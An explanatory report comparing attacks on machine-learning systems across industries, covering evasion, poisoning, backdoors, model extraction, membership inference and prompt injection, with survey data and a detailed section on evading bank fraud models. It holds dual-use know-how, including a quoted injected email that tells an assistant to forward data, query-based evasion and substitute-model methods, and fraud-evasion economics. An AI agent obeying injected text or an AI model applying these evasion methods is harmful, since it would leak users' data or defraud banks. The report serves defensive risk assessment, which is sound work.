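# Which attacks on AI systems matter most in which industries

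## Kinds of attack and what decides their weight

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A training algorithm adjusts a long list of numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the system's outputs fit a large body of data. The resulting model takes an input, such as a card payment or a chest X-ray, and returns an output, such as a fraud score or a diagnosis. Because the model depends on data, it is open to attacks that ordinary software is not. Someone who can slip records into the training set, or choose inputs and observe the outputs, can do harm without breaking into a computer. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

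Researchers have demonstrated attacks on models for images, text, speech, network traffic and tables of medical or financial records, so most models in commercial use are probably open to some attack in principle. Knowing this is of limited help to a hospital with one security officer who must decide which attacks to prioritise. How much an attack matters depends largely on the organisation and its enemies, and the same technique can cost companies money every day in one industry while having little practical importance in another.

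The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards, provides a shared vocabulary for these attacks. Its March 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the property it breaks, and what the attacker can control and knows. The stage is either training or deployment, when the finished model is in use. The properties come from older computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker, an attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting timely and reliable service, and an attack on confidentiality leaks restricted information. The taxonomy excludes break-ins to the underlying computers, for instance with a stolen administrator password, though these can cause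 the same losses. The main attacks compare as follows on these terms.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must reach | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | An input, and often the model's answers to test queries | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Part of the training data and a later input | Integrity |
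| Model extraction | Use | Answers to many queries | Confidentiality of the model |
| Privacy attack | Use | Answers to queries, sometimes the parameters | Confidentiality of the training data |
| Prompt injection | Use | Text that ends up in front of a language model | Any of the three |

### Fooling, corrupting and copying a model

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The model stays the same. Early work on image classifiers framed this as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change *δ* to an image *x* that makes the model *f* return a chosen wrong label *t*.

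minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small adjustment to each pixel moves the output furthest towards *t*, make that adjustment, and repeat until the label changes. A person may see no difference in the altered image. Attackers can also use physical objects, such as the spectacle frames one team printed, which made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else.

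Real attackers seem to need less mathematics than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that collect passwords. Of 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as deliberate evasions, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients. Money spent hardening a model against gradient-based attacks may therefore not stop an attacker who blurs a logo.

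Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as he wants. An attack on availability aims to make the model so inaccurate that its owner gives up on it, while an attack on integrity aims for wrong answers on a few chosen cases and good ones everywhere else. General damage usually shows up in the accuracy figures that competent teams already watch, but a handful of wrong answers does not. Vassilev and colleagues call these targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

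Around 2016 attackers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending it millions of emails, hoping to shift what it counted as spam so that later malicious mail would get through. They could try this from outside because the filter kept learning from the mail it received. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on software that flags suspicious network traffic, treats poisoning as a continuing but less frequent risk in deployed systems because it requires access to the training pipeline. That is right when a company keeps its pipeline to itself, but when a model retrains on whatever the public sends in, every user already has some access. Outsiders also have some access to the training of models that learn from the open web. Some publishers of training sets distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may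 be able to buy some of the listed domains and put his own material there.

Attackers often have only partial control over the training data. In most predictive systems, each training example has a label, such as "malware" or "harmless". An attacker who can submit a file to a malware-scanning service usually can't choose the label the service gives it. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning. It tends to take more poisoned examples than poisoning where the attacker also sets the labels, but it is more realistic for many businesses.

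A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published case, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The finished classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Vassilev and colleagues count backdoors as the only attacks in the literature on predictive models that require control of both training data and later inputs. An attacker who can contaminate a dataset but can't give the finished model an input therefore has little use for a backdoor, unless he has a partner who can. Attackers can also plant backdoors through the training code, which matters when a company outsources training.

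In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries, records the answers, and uses them to build a working copy, while the original keeps working normally. Practitioners call this distillation when the answers are used to train another model. If a company sells property valuations by the query, for example, a rival could buy fifty thousand valuations, train a model on them, and stop paying. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy, in general, takes too much computation to be practical. These results offer the company limited reassurance, because the rival only needs a model that is about as good on the houses people ask about.

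Weight theft differs from model extraction in that the thief takes the file of learned parameters itself. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for studying how defences and risks interact, groups both under "unauthorized model ownership", since either way someone else ends up with a copy of the model. But the two attacks require largely different defences. Limits on queries, for example, slow extraction but don't protect a file on a badly configured server.

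Privacy attacks also run on queries, and their target is the data behind the model. The basic one is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. It rests on a simple regularity: training pushes down the model's error, or loss, on the examples it was trained on, so those examples tend to have lower loss than new ones. One widely used version guesses that a record (*x*, *y*) was a training example whenever

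loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) < *τ*

with the threshold *τ* set at the average loss over the training examples. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct guess about a named person amounts to a diagnosis. Other privacy attacks reconstruct parts of records, infer a missing attribute of a person, or estimate what share of the whole dataset has some sensitive trait.

Vassilev and colleagues classify extraction as a privacy attack, along with membership inference, and so does the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, does the same, though it notes that extraction strictly targets the model's confidentiality, not anyone's privacy. It groups them because researchers commonly analyse the two together and because an extracted copy can make later privacy attacks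 possible. It is better to separate them when weighing losses, because extraction costs the model's owner money, while membership inference harms people who may never have heard of the owner. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, protects those people but does not guarantee protection against extraction.

### White-box and black-box access

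An attack is white-box when the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attacks cover the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but none of its parameters.

Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. The paper on network intrusion detectors dismisses these attacks as unrealistic in practice, because outsiders do not see inside a deployed detector. This seems fair for that kind of product, but keeping a system's internals hidden does not reliably protect it. Black-box evasion works quite well. An attacker who sees only the final label can still trace the boundary between two labels by querying the system, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. He can also train a substitute model, attack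 it with full knowledge of how it works, and use the resulting inputs on the real target. These inputs often work there too, which Vassilev and colleagues call transferability.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If an organisation runs one of these models, every attacker has white-box access to the starting point of its system, however the organisation protects its own servers. Attackers can also practise on these models, since some attacks that researchers found on open models also worked on closed ones. It is therefore useful to ask how close an outsider can get to white-box access to a system, and what that would take. Extraction is one way to get closer, so it is often a step towards some other attack.

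### Prompt injection and generative AI

The attacks described so far target predictive models, which output a label, a score or a forecast. NIST describes generative AI as creating new content, such as text or images, in response to prompts. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on the two types separately. Poisoning and extraction apply to both, but generative systems also face attacks that have no close counterpart in predictive models such as fraud scorers and image classifiers.

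Part of the reason is who does the work. A bank can collect data, train a fraud model and run it itself. With generative AI, one company commonly trains a large general-purpose model, a second adapts it, and a third builds the product, so a weakness introduced at the first stage can reach many products. Attackers also have an extra goal. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a user may try to get around these refusals (a jailbreak). Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse enablement" to integrity, availability and privacy to cover this goal.

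A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, receives as one stream of text the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any document or web page the system fetches. Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The injection is direct when the user types it. It is indirect when a third party plants it in something the model later reads, and the user is then often the victim.

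Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of an email sent to an AI assistant that handles email automatically. The message begins "Assistant: forward the" and then specifies what to send. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, since anyone can send an email.

Prompt injection resembles evasion in that the attacker shapes an input at the time of use and leaves the model unchanged. Some of the methods are also the same. Researchers have used gradient search, the technique behind the altered images used in evasion, to find strings of characters that make a language model comply. But injection can have wider effects. Evading a spam filter gets one email delivered, while an injected instruction can trigger any action available to the system around the model. If that system is an agent, meaning one in which a language model chooses and carries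 out actions with software tools, it may be able to run code or send files. An injection can make an assistant give false summaries, tie it up with pointless work, or have it pass on private documents, so it can compromise integrity, availability and confidentiality.

Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts that the two are similar but warns against taking comfort from the comparison. Programmers can stop SQL injection at the root because they can tell the database exactly which part of a query is data. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", the next fragment of text to predict, so prompt injection may never go away completely.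 If that is right, an organisation has to control the damage by restricting the system's permissions, which moves the decision from the engineers who train models to the managers who grant those permissions.

### Four questions for every case

Vassilev and colleagues list possible attacks in their taxonomy, but deliberately leave out how organisations should make decisions about AI in light of them. They also recommend no level of acceptable risk, because that depends on the application. Answering four questions fills most of this gap.

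1. Who can reach the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the weights?
2. What does the attacker gain?
3. What does a success cost, and whom?
4. What does prevention cost?

An attacker's reach, meaning what they are able to change, limits which attacks are possible. Anyone with a payment card can send inputs to a fraud model, whereas a model that reads scans inside a hospital may take inputs only from the hospital's own machines. Security engineers call a description of an attacker's aim, knowledge and reach a threat model.

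Gain matters because attackers have limited resources. A weakness that can be exploited but yields nothing valuable attracts researchers and few criminals. The gain can be indirect, as when someone copies a model to practise evading it.

Who bears the harm from an attack matters as well as how large it is. A bank that refunds a defrauded customer bears the loss itself, so it has a strong reason to prevent the next fraud. When a model leaks that a patient was in a study, most of the harm falls on the patient, and a hospital that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

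Many controls (measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful) have drawbacks beyond their purchase price, because they make the system they protect worse in some way. Adversarial training, in which developers add evasive inputs with their correct labels to the training data, makes a model harder to fool, but it takes a lot of computing power and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Differential privacy can also lower accuracy. A cap on queries annoys paying customers, and a determined attacker with money can get round it. For a fraud model that screens millions of honest payments, a small loss of accuracy may cost more than the attack.

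The answers can be put into a single figure:

expected annual loss = successful attacks per year × loss per success

If fraudsters get past a payment model four times a year and each success costs $30,000, the annual loss is $120,000. By this measure, a control is worth having if it reduces that loss by more than its own annual cost, including lost accuracy and lost customers.

The formula can give very different dangers the same value. A 1% annual chance of a $12 million loss also comes to $120,000 a year, but a small firm that could survive the series of frauds would not survive the single large loss. The number of successful attacks is also the harder input to find, because victims of AI attacks publish little. Where even a rough estimate is impossible, attacks have to be ranked by cruder methods.

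### Industry and type of organisation

Of the four questions, industry does much to determine what a successful attack is worth, who wants it, and what the law makes the victim pay. It has much less bearing on reach, which depends on what the organisation does with AI. NIST is drafting control overlays, which are selections from its general catalogue of security controls adapted to AI, and it organises them by what an organisation does with AI rather than by industry. There are overlays for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, for adapting a generative assistant, for running one agent or several, and for developers.

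A bank that trains its own fraud model on its own payment records has to guard both the records and the process that labels them, because a fraudster who gets bad payments recorded as good ones poisons the next version of the model. The bank also holds the model's weights, which could be stolen, and any facts the model leaks are about the bank's own customers. In return, the bank can inspect the data, retrain after an attack, and decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

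The other bank buys its model from a supplier. Poisoning and weight theft now mostly happen at the supplier, where the bank can neither see nor prevent them, and a backdoor would already be in the model when the bank received it. The supplier may sell much the same model to thirty other banks, so an attack that works against one bank is likely to work against the rest. If the bank trains the model further on its own data, it takes on some of the first bank's duties and is still exposed to the supplier's risks, since researchers have shown that backdoors can survive such training.

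Evasion hardly changes whether a bank builds its fraud model or buys it, because the fraudster still decides what payment to submit. But a bank that buys its model relies on the supplier to retrain it. The bank bears the loss from each successful fraud, while the supplier loses nothing until the contract comes up for renewal.

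## How often attacks are possible and reported

Researchers who publish an attack usually assume the attacker has some access to the system, for example to part of the training data or to unlimited answers from the model. To find out how often working systems give outsiders that much access, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems or prepare the data for them. The survey ran from April to July 2023. Each participant chose one project and described who could access its training data, parameters, inputs and outputs.

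These answers are now more than three years old. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they did not study prompt injection. The figures best describe how companies ran their own models in 2023.

### What outsiders could reach

The largest group of participants (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs to the model and see its outputs but kept the training data and parameters private. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, 7.4% let them send inputs but not see the outputs, and only 1.8% gave them full access. About a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the four questions, which lowers all these shares. Among those who answered all four, about 44% gave access only to inputs and outputs, and about 34% gave no access.

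Grosse and colleagues then checked how often the conditions for each attack held.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Share of participants whose project allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The parameters, and a way to send inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | A way to send inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | A way to send inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | A way to send inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
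| Data poisoning, directly | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor, directly | The training data, and a way to send inputs | 4.7% |

White-box evasion, which much academic work assumes, was possible in about one in 25 projects. Each of the three black-box attacks was possible in roughly a third. The differences among those three are too small to mean much, since Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at around 6%.

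Black-box evasion typically takes up to 1,000 queries, and many projects did not allow that many. When asked how many queries an outsider could make over the model's lifetime, 36.5% of participants said none and 15.6% said fewer than 100. About 24% allowed 1,000 or more, enough for an attacker who needs 1,000 queries, and most of those set no limit.

Extraction usually needs more queries. Grosse and colleagues compared participants' answers with 40 published extraction attacks, of which 26 needed at least 1,000 queries and 10 needed more than 100,000. Fewer than 17% of participants allowed outsiders more than 100,000 queries. The 15.6% with no limit could easily add a cap, which would prevent anyone with a single account from carrying out the attacks that need the most queries.

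The table probably understates exposure to attacks by customers, though. Grosse and colleagues counted employees and clients as insiders, and reserved "third party" for the general public. A participant whose model answers only paying customers could therefore have truthfully described it as under access control. But banks and sellers of property valuations have to worry about dishonest customers, so for companies like these the figures for evasion and extraction are probably too low.

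### Public data and borrowed models

These results may understate the risk of poisoning because the question was about access to the finished dataset. Outsiders could not access the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data was open to anyone in 6.6%. But a company can restrict access to a dataset and still have filled it with material that strangers wrote.

Many participants who kept their training data closed still took some of it from public sources such as the internet. At least 42% took 1% or more of their data from such sources, and 10% took more than three quarters, while 47.1% used none. An attacker who can edit a public source can alter the data that companies take from it without access to their servers.

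It is harder to say how much of the data an attacker could change. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues looked at, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. They compared this range with the share of data that their participants took from public sources. Few participants fell within it, and most used either very little public data or a lot. Grosse and colleagues concluded that many researchers had studied a situation that is rare in practice.

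Even this comparison overstates what an attacker can do. When a company takes 40% of its data from the web, one attacker may control only a few pages among millions, so the share of public data is the most an attacker could alter. For a company judging its own risk, the papers that matter are the smaller group in which altering less than 3% of the data was enough.

Attackers can also reach a company's system through a model that someone else trained. Almost half the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned such a model, meaning that they trained it further on their own data, and only 24.3% used no outside models. An attacker who poisons the original model doesn't need access to these companies' data, and the resulting backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when a company's own data is clean.

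Grosse and colleagues found that companies that had been running AI for longer tended to use a smaller share of public training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). The correlation with the participant's own experience of AI was similar (−0.23). Neither security experience nor company size had a measurable relation to how open a project was. This suggests that few of these access arrangements were security decisions. An online service, for example, lets strangers query its model because that is the service it provides.

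### Who answered the survey

Grosse and colleagues suggest that industry may help explain who gives access to what, but they did not test this, and their sample would have allowed only a weak test. Healthcare made up 15.5% of participants, cybersecurity 13.7%, car makers and their suppliers 9.2%, and finance and insurance 4.8%, or about 13 people. If one of those 13 had answered differently, the figure for finance would have moved by almost eight percentage points. The table's 34.6% for black-box evasion is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of banks where that attack is possible.

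Grosse and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities for AI practitioners, so the 6% margin of error, which assumes a more random sample, is optimistic. About three quarters of the participants worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe, and a third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. Participants could also report only the access they knew about. Someone unaware that a colleague had left a test server open would have answered "not accessible", which is one reason the researchers think the real exposure may be higher.

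### Why practitioners fear or dismiss an attack

In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the same group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gave 139 practitioners a two-sentence description of each attack without naming it, asked how relevant it was to them, and invited them to say why. Two of the researchers then sorted the written answers by the reason given. These were the most common reasons, with the number of people who gave each:

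| Attack | Commonest reason for calling it relevant | Commonest reason for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | It matters in our application (10) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14) |
| Evasion | It would make the model perform worse (11) | Outsiders can't reach the inputs (11) |
| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It doesn't apply to our use (10) |
| Model extraction | We would lose intellectual property (8) | It doesn't apply to our use (13) |

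Practitioners who took an attack seriously mostly talked about the harm it would do them, while those who dismissed it mostly talked about attackers' access. Eight also doubted that anyone would bother with poisoning, seven said the same of evasion, and three each said so of membership inference and extraction. Practitioners therefore considered access, attackers' gains and their own losses without being prompted, but hardly any of the common answers concerned the cost of prevention.

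Some of the dismissals are convincing. One participant's organisation trained only on clinical studies it ran itself, which leaves little opportunity for an outsider to insert records. Others replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worth little, or trained on public data, so membership inference would reveal nothing. Other dismissals are weaker. One person dismissed poisoning because very little of the training data was public, though a very small amount can be enough for an attack. Five of those who dismissed evasion defended the quality of their training data, which has almost nothing to do with evasion.

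Grosse and colleagues also included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Reassuringly, participants rated it clearly below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so the ratings evidently measure more than experience.

Industry affected these ratings less than one might expect. Healthcare workers were no more worried about membership inference than other participants, but the sample included only 18 of them, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. People at IT security companies were more worried than others about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. Participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about every real attack on the list. They may have understood the danger better, or people who worry about such attacks may be more likely to learn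 about them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem arises with any panel of experts.

### What experts believe about each sector

The largest recent attempt to compare sectors relies on such a panel. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For "AI security vulnerabilities", the category closest to the attacks discussed here, 103 people claimed expertise.

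The experts scored how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Across all the risks, they rated information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. Hotels and restaurants, the arts, and a group made up of farming, mining, construction and manufacturing scored lower, typically 2 or 3.

Saeri and colleagues single out finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to fraud, AI system failures and AI security vulnerabilities. For health care, they instead stress loss of privacy, discrimination and too much reliance on AI, each with a median score of 4. The companies that supply computing power and data to AI developers scored low on most risks, but AI security vulnerabilities were one of four exceptions.

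These scores are less specific than they look, partly because the categories are broad. The definition of AI security vulnerabilities covers flaws in AI systems, in the tools for building them and in hardware, whether the result is a break-in, a leak or a manipulated output. A high score for finance could therefore reflect worry about evasion, stolen customer data or both, so it does little to help a bank choose between a better fraud model and better access controls. The sectors are just as broad. Saeri and colleagues started from the standard North American list of industries and merged several entries, so an online retailer, a haulage company and a power grid all share one score.

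The scores also don't measure how often attacks happen, so a sector could be rated extremely vulnerable to an attack that no one has tried there. Saeri and colleagues defined the vulnerability of organisations and people involved with AI as their exposure (how much they depend on or deal with AI) combined with their sensitivity (how badly they would be hurt if the harm occurred).

The experts did estimate probabilities in another part of the study, by spreading 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years. For each of the 24 risks, including AI security vulnerabilities, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 5%, even assuming sensible countermeasures. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and give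 reasons to suspect that they are too high. Specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert was rating their own field.

The study by Saeri and colleagues is useful for deciding where a successful attack might do the most harm, but it can't supply the number of successful attacks per year needed to calculate an expected annual loss. Agreement among the experts doesn't change this. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus on a vulnerability score when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it (their supplement gives the second figure as 50%). But the experts had read one another's answers before giving their final scores, so those scores are not independent observations.

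### Reported attacks and unnoticed ones

The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues includes a small count of reported attacks. Of its 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system they worked with. The researchers asked them to describe what had happened, and most of the answers did not clearly describe an attack on AI. Six described data breaches with no clear link to machine learning. Four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders who took over computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine gave no usable detail.

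That left five people, or 3.6% of the sample, who reported attacks on machine learning. Three described evasion. In one case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their results. The other two cases involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two people described poisoning. One gave a vague answer, and the other said that workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

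Up to 35 of the 139 participants were academics with no industry experience, who would have had little chance to see an attack. Leaving them out raises the share only to about 5%. About half of the participants rated their chance of suffering an attack in the following year as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

Comparing this with the 2023 survey shows a wide gap between possible and reported attacks. Outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion or extraction in about a third of projects, yet fewer than one practitioner in twenty could describe an attack of any kind, and nobody described an extraction. The samples and years differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. The gap could mean that attackers mostly have easier ways to make money, or that attacks happen and no one notices them. When Grosse and colleagues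 asked about security worries before mentioning any particular attack, ordinary security problems came up 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times, which fits the first explanation.

Both are probably true, and the balance between them varies by attack. An attack appears in the statistics only if someone notices that something went wrong, recognises it as an attack on the model, and reports it outside the organisation.

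reported attacks = actual attacks × share noticed × share recognised × share disclosed

The first step is easy for payment fraud, because customers complain about strange charges and the bank records a loss. The second is harder, because the bank may record the case as card fraud without checking whether the thief had shaped the payment to get past the model. The evasions of the phishing detector described earlier became known only because researchers looked for them.

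Poisoning is harder to notice, since a targeted attack barely changes the model's measured accuracy, and even a visible drop in quality can have other causes. One participant in the 2022 survey described a case that looked like poisoning. A single family of malware had swamped the training data and made the new model worse than the old one, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Someone less careful might have reported an attack, and a real attack could just as easily be mistaken for a configuration error.

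Extraction and membership inference are even harder to notice. The model keeps working, no money goes missing, and the only trace is a series of queries that may look like a heavy user's. A victim of extraction may suspect it when a rival launches a similar product, or may never find out. Membership inference usually harms people who don't hold the query logs.

In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100. The answers centred on 50 and spread evenly to either side, and the researchers concluded that they were too uninformative to analyse. The question may have been at fault, but this pattern is also what one would expect if participants had no idea how likely they were to notice an attack.

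Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. The public AI Incident Database depends heavily on press coverage, and it includes accidents and misuse of AI as well as attacks on it. ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques run by the US non-profit MITRE, includes researchers' demonstrations among its case studies, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that a criminal has tried the technique. Surveys of data breaches count only cases in which someone obtained data without permission, so they omit fraudulent payments that a model fails to detect and rivals who copy a model through a paid account. None of these sources records how many AI systems ran without incident, so their counts can't be turned into rates without further data.

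An organisation can still learn from years in which it detects no attacks, if it knows roughly what share of attacks it would notice. Suppose a company would notice 5% of extraction attempts. If 13 rivals copied its model in a year, it would have a 0.95¹³, or about 51%, chance of noticing none of them. For a bank that notices 90% of successful frauds, the chance of missing 13 in a row is about one in ten trillion. A clean record is therefore good evidence that fraud is rare, but weak evidence about extraction until someone starts checking the query logs.

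## Banks: evading fraud models and identity checks

For most banks, evasion is the attack on AI to deal with first, because almost anyone can send an input to the models that screen card payments, loan applications and new customers. A thief with a stolen card number can try a payment at any hour, the bank has to answer within seconds, and each approval earns him money.

The thief learns from refusals too. If a $900 purchase fails and a $300 purchase at the same shop goes through, he knows something about which purchases the model blocks and can use it with the next stolen card. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of evasion against models that use tabular data in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025). They consider black-box attacks like this one more common in practice than white-box attacks.

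A small increase in a thief's success rate can raise his profit a lot. Suppose he buys 100 stolen card numbers at $10 each and tries one $300 purchase with each. If the bank's model lets 5% through, he collects $1,500 and makes a $500 profit. If he learns how to get 10% through, his profit rises to $2,000. At 3% he loses $100 and may well try another bank. The bank therefore only needs to stop enough evasions to make the attack unprofitable.

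*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites worldwide card-fraud losses of $33.41 billion for 2024, and *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites losses of £574.2 million for the United Kingdom in 2020. Both figures cover all card fraud, including payments that thieves made no effort to disguise. They are therefore rough upper limits on the losses from evading card-fraud models, and the true amount could be far lower.

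### What a thief can change

Fraud models usually work on tables with a row for each payment and a column for each fact about it. A thief can change only some of these facts, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel. Zeng and colleagues distinguish between facts that a customer supplies, or determines by making the transaction, and records that a bank or credit bureau keeps. For a thief who wants to use a stolen card at an online shop, the facts divide roughly as follows.

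| Fact | Can the thief change it? |
|---|---|
| Amount | Yes, but a smaller purchase earns him less |
| Merchant and type of goods | Yes, among shops that sell something he can resell |
| Time of the payment | Yes, until the owner notices and cancels the card |
| Delivery address | Yes, but he needs somewhere to collect the goods |
| Cardholder's past spending | No |
| Age of the account and repayment record | No |
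| Credit-bureau record (used mainly for loans) | No |
| The bank's internal risk scores | No, and he can't see them |

A fraud model can combine facts a thief controls with facts he doesn't. For example, it may compare the amount of a payment, which the thief chooses, with the cardholder's average payment, which he can't change and probably doesn't know. A $300 purchase may be routine for one cardholder and twenty times the usual amount for another, so what the thief learns from one refused card only partly helps him with the next.

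Fraudsters can also shape account history more than the table suggests. Someone who opens his own account can behave well for a year and then borrow up to the limit. This takes time and money, so it makes more sense for a large fraud than for a $300 purchase.

The facts in a record also have to be consistent. An amount can't be negative, and a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. A bank's software can reject a record that breaks such a rule before it reaches the fraud model, so an attack that produces impossible records poses little danger.

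An experiment by Fok and colleagues shows that a simple fraud model is fragile, but it doesn't establish that a thief could exploit this. They trained the model on 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. When they altered the data for the frauds that the model had caught, the share of frauds it detected fell from 92% to 56%. The published data is anonymised, so every column except the time and the amount is a statistical mixture of the original facts. In the example they print, the attack moved each column by about 2.2, which hardly affected the time or the amount but was a large change for many of the mixtures. A thief can't set these mixtures directly, and there may be no real purchase that would produce the values he needs.

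### Attacks that keep records valid

Zeng and colleagues published a benchmark in August 2026 to measure how much these restrictions protect a model. They used four public datasets: the 2013 card payments, online payments from IEEE-CIS, simulated card payments from Sparkov, and loans from the US lender Lending Club. The loan model predicts which borrowers will default rather than detecting fraud.

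In the main experiments, a white-box attack on a neural network changes each record in ten small steps. Zeng and colleagues ran this attack under three protocols:

1. The attacker can change any column, and nobody checks whether the result is valid.
2. The attack is the same, but the researchers discard invalid records afterwards.
3. The attack repairs the record after every step so that it still obeys the main rules. A stricter version also freezes the columns that a real attacker couldn't change.

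The loan data shows how a repair works. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount borrowed *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises only the instalment, to $340, the figures no longer describe a possible loan. The repair step resets the instalment to $332.14, and the attack continues from there.

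Zeng and colleagues then counted the records that were valid and also changed the model's prediction. These are the averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, with some columns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

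The attack succeeded more than 700 times as often when it was designed to produce valid loan records. A lender that instead only discarded invalid records afterwards would find fewer than four successful attacks and might wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

On the loan data, the count rose when columns were frozen, although one would expect freezing to make the attack harder. This is probably because the repair step fixed only the instalment. Without the freeze, the attack could still break other rules, for instance by pushing a borrower's number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. Freezing such columns prevented this and raised the share of altered records that were valid from 78% to 100%. The model's performance fell just as far as it had without the freeze, so the fields a borrower can influence, such as the loan amount, income and purpose, were evidently enough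 to fool it.

On IEEE-CIS, by contrast, freezing columns cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues say this is because the online-payment model relied heavily on columns the attacker couldn't change, while the loan model relied on ones he could.

A bank can list the inputs that matter most to its models and identify which ones a customer can alter without anyone checking. It can then find ways to verify them. For example, checking income against tax records makes it much harder for a customer to falsify, which may protect the model more than any change to its training.

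Validity rules alone protect models less than some researchers have thought. Earlier work reported that attacks on tabular models succeeded at most 60% of the time when they had to respect such rules, and concluded that the rules made models more robust. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, reached a success rate of 87.6% with the same kind of rules and a better attack. They also built a system that learns the rules from sample data, so an attacker with suitable data may not need an expert to write them. Their results come from white-box attacks on neural networks, as do the main results of Zeng and colleagues.

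### How far the results apply to a working bank

Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the loan data and kept a fifth of that, about 26,800 loans, for testing. The 2,832.3 changed predictions are therefore roughly 11% of the test set. The researchers counted every changed prediction as a success, but some may be good loans that the model reclassified as bad, which would not help a dishonest borrower.

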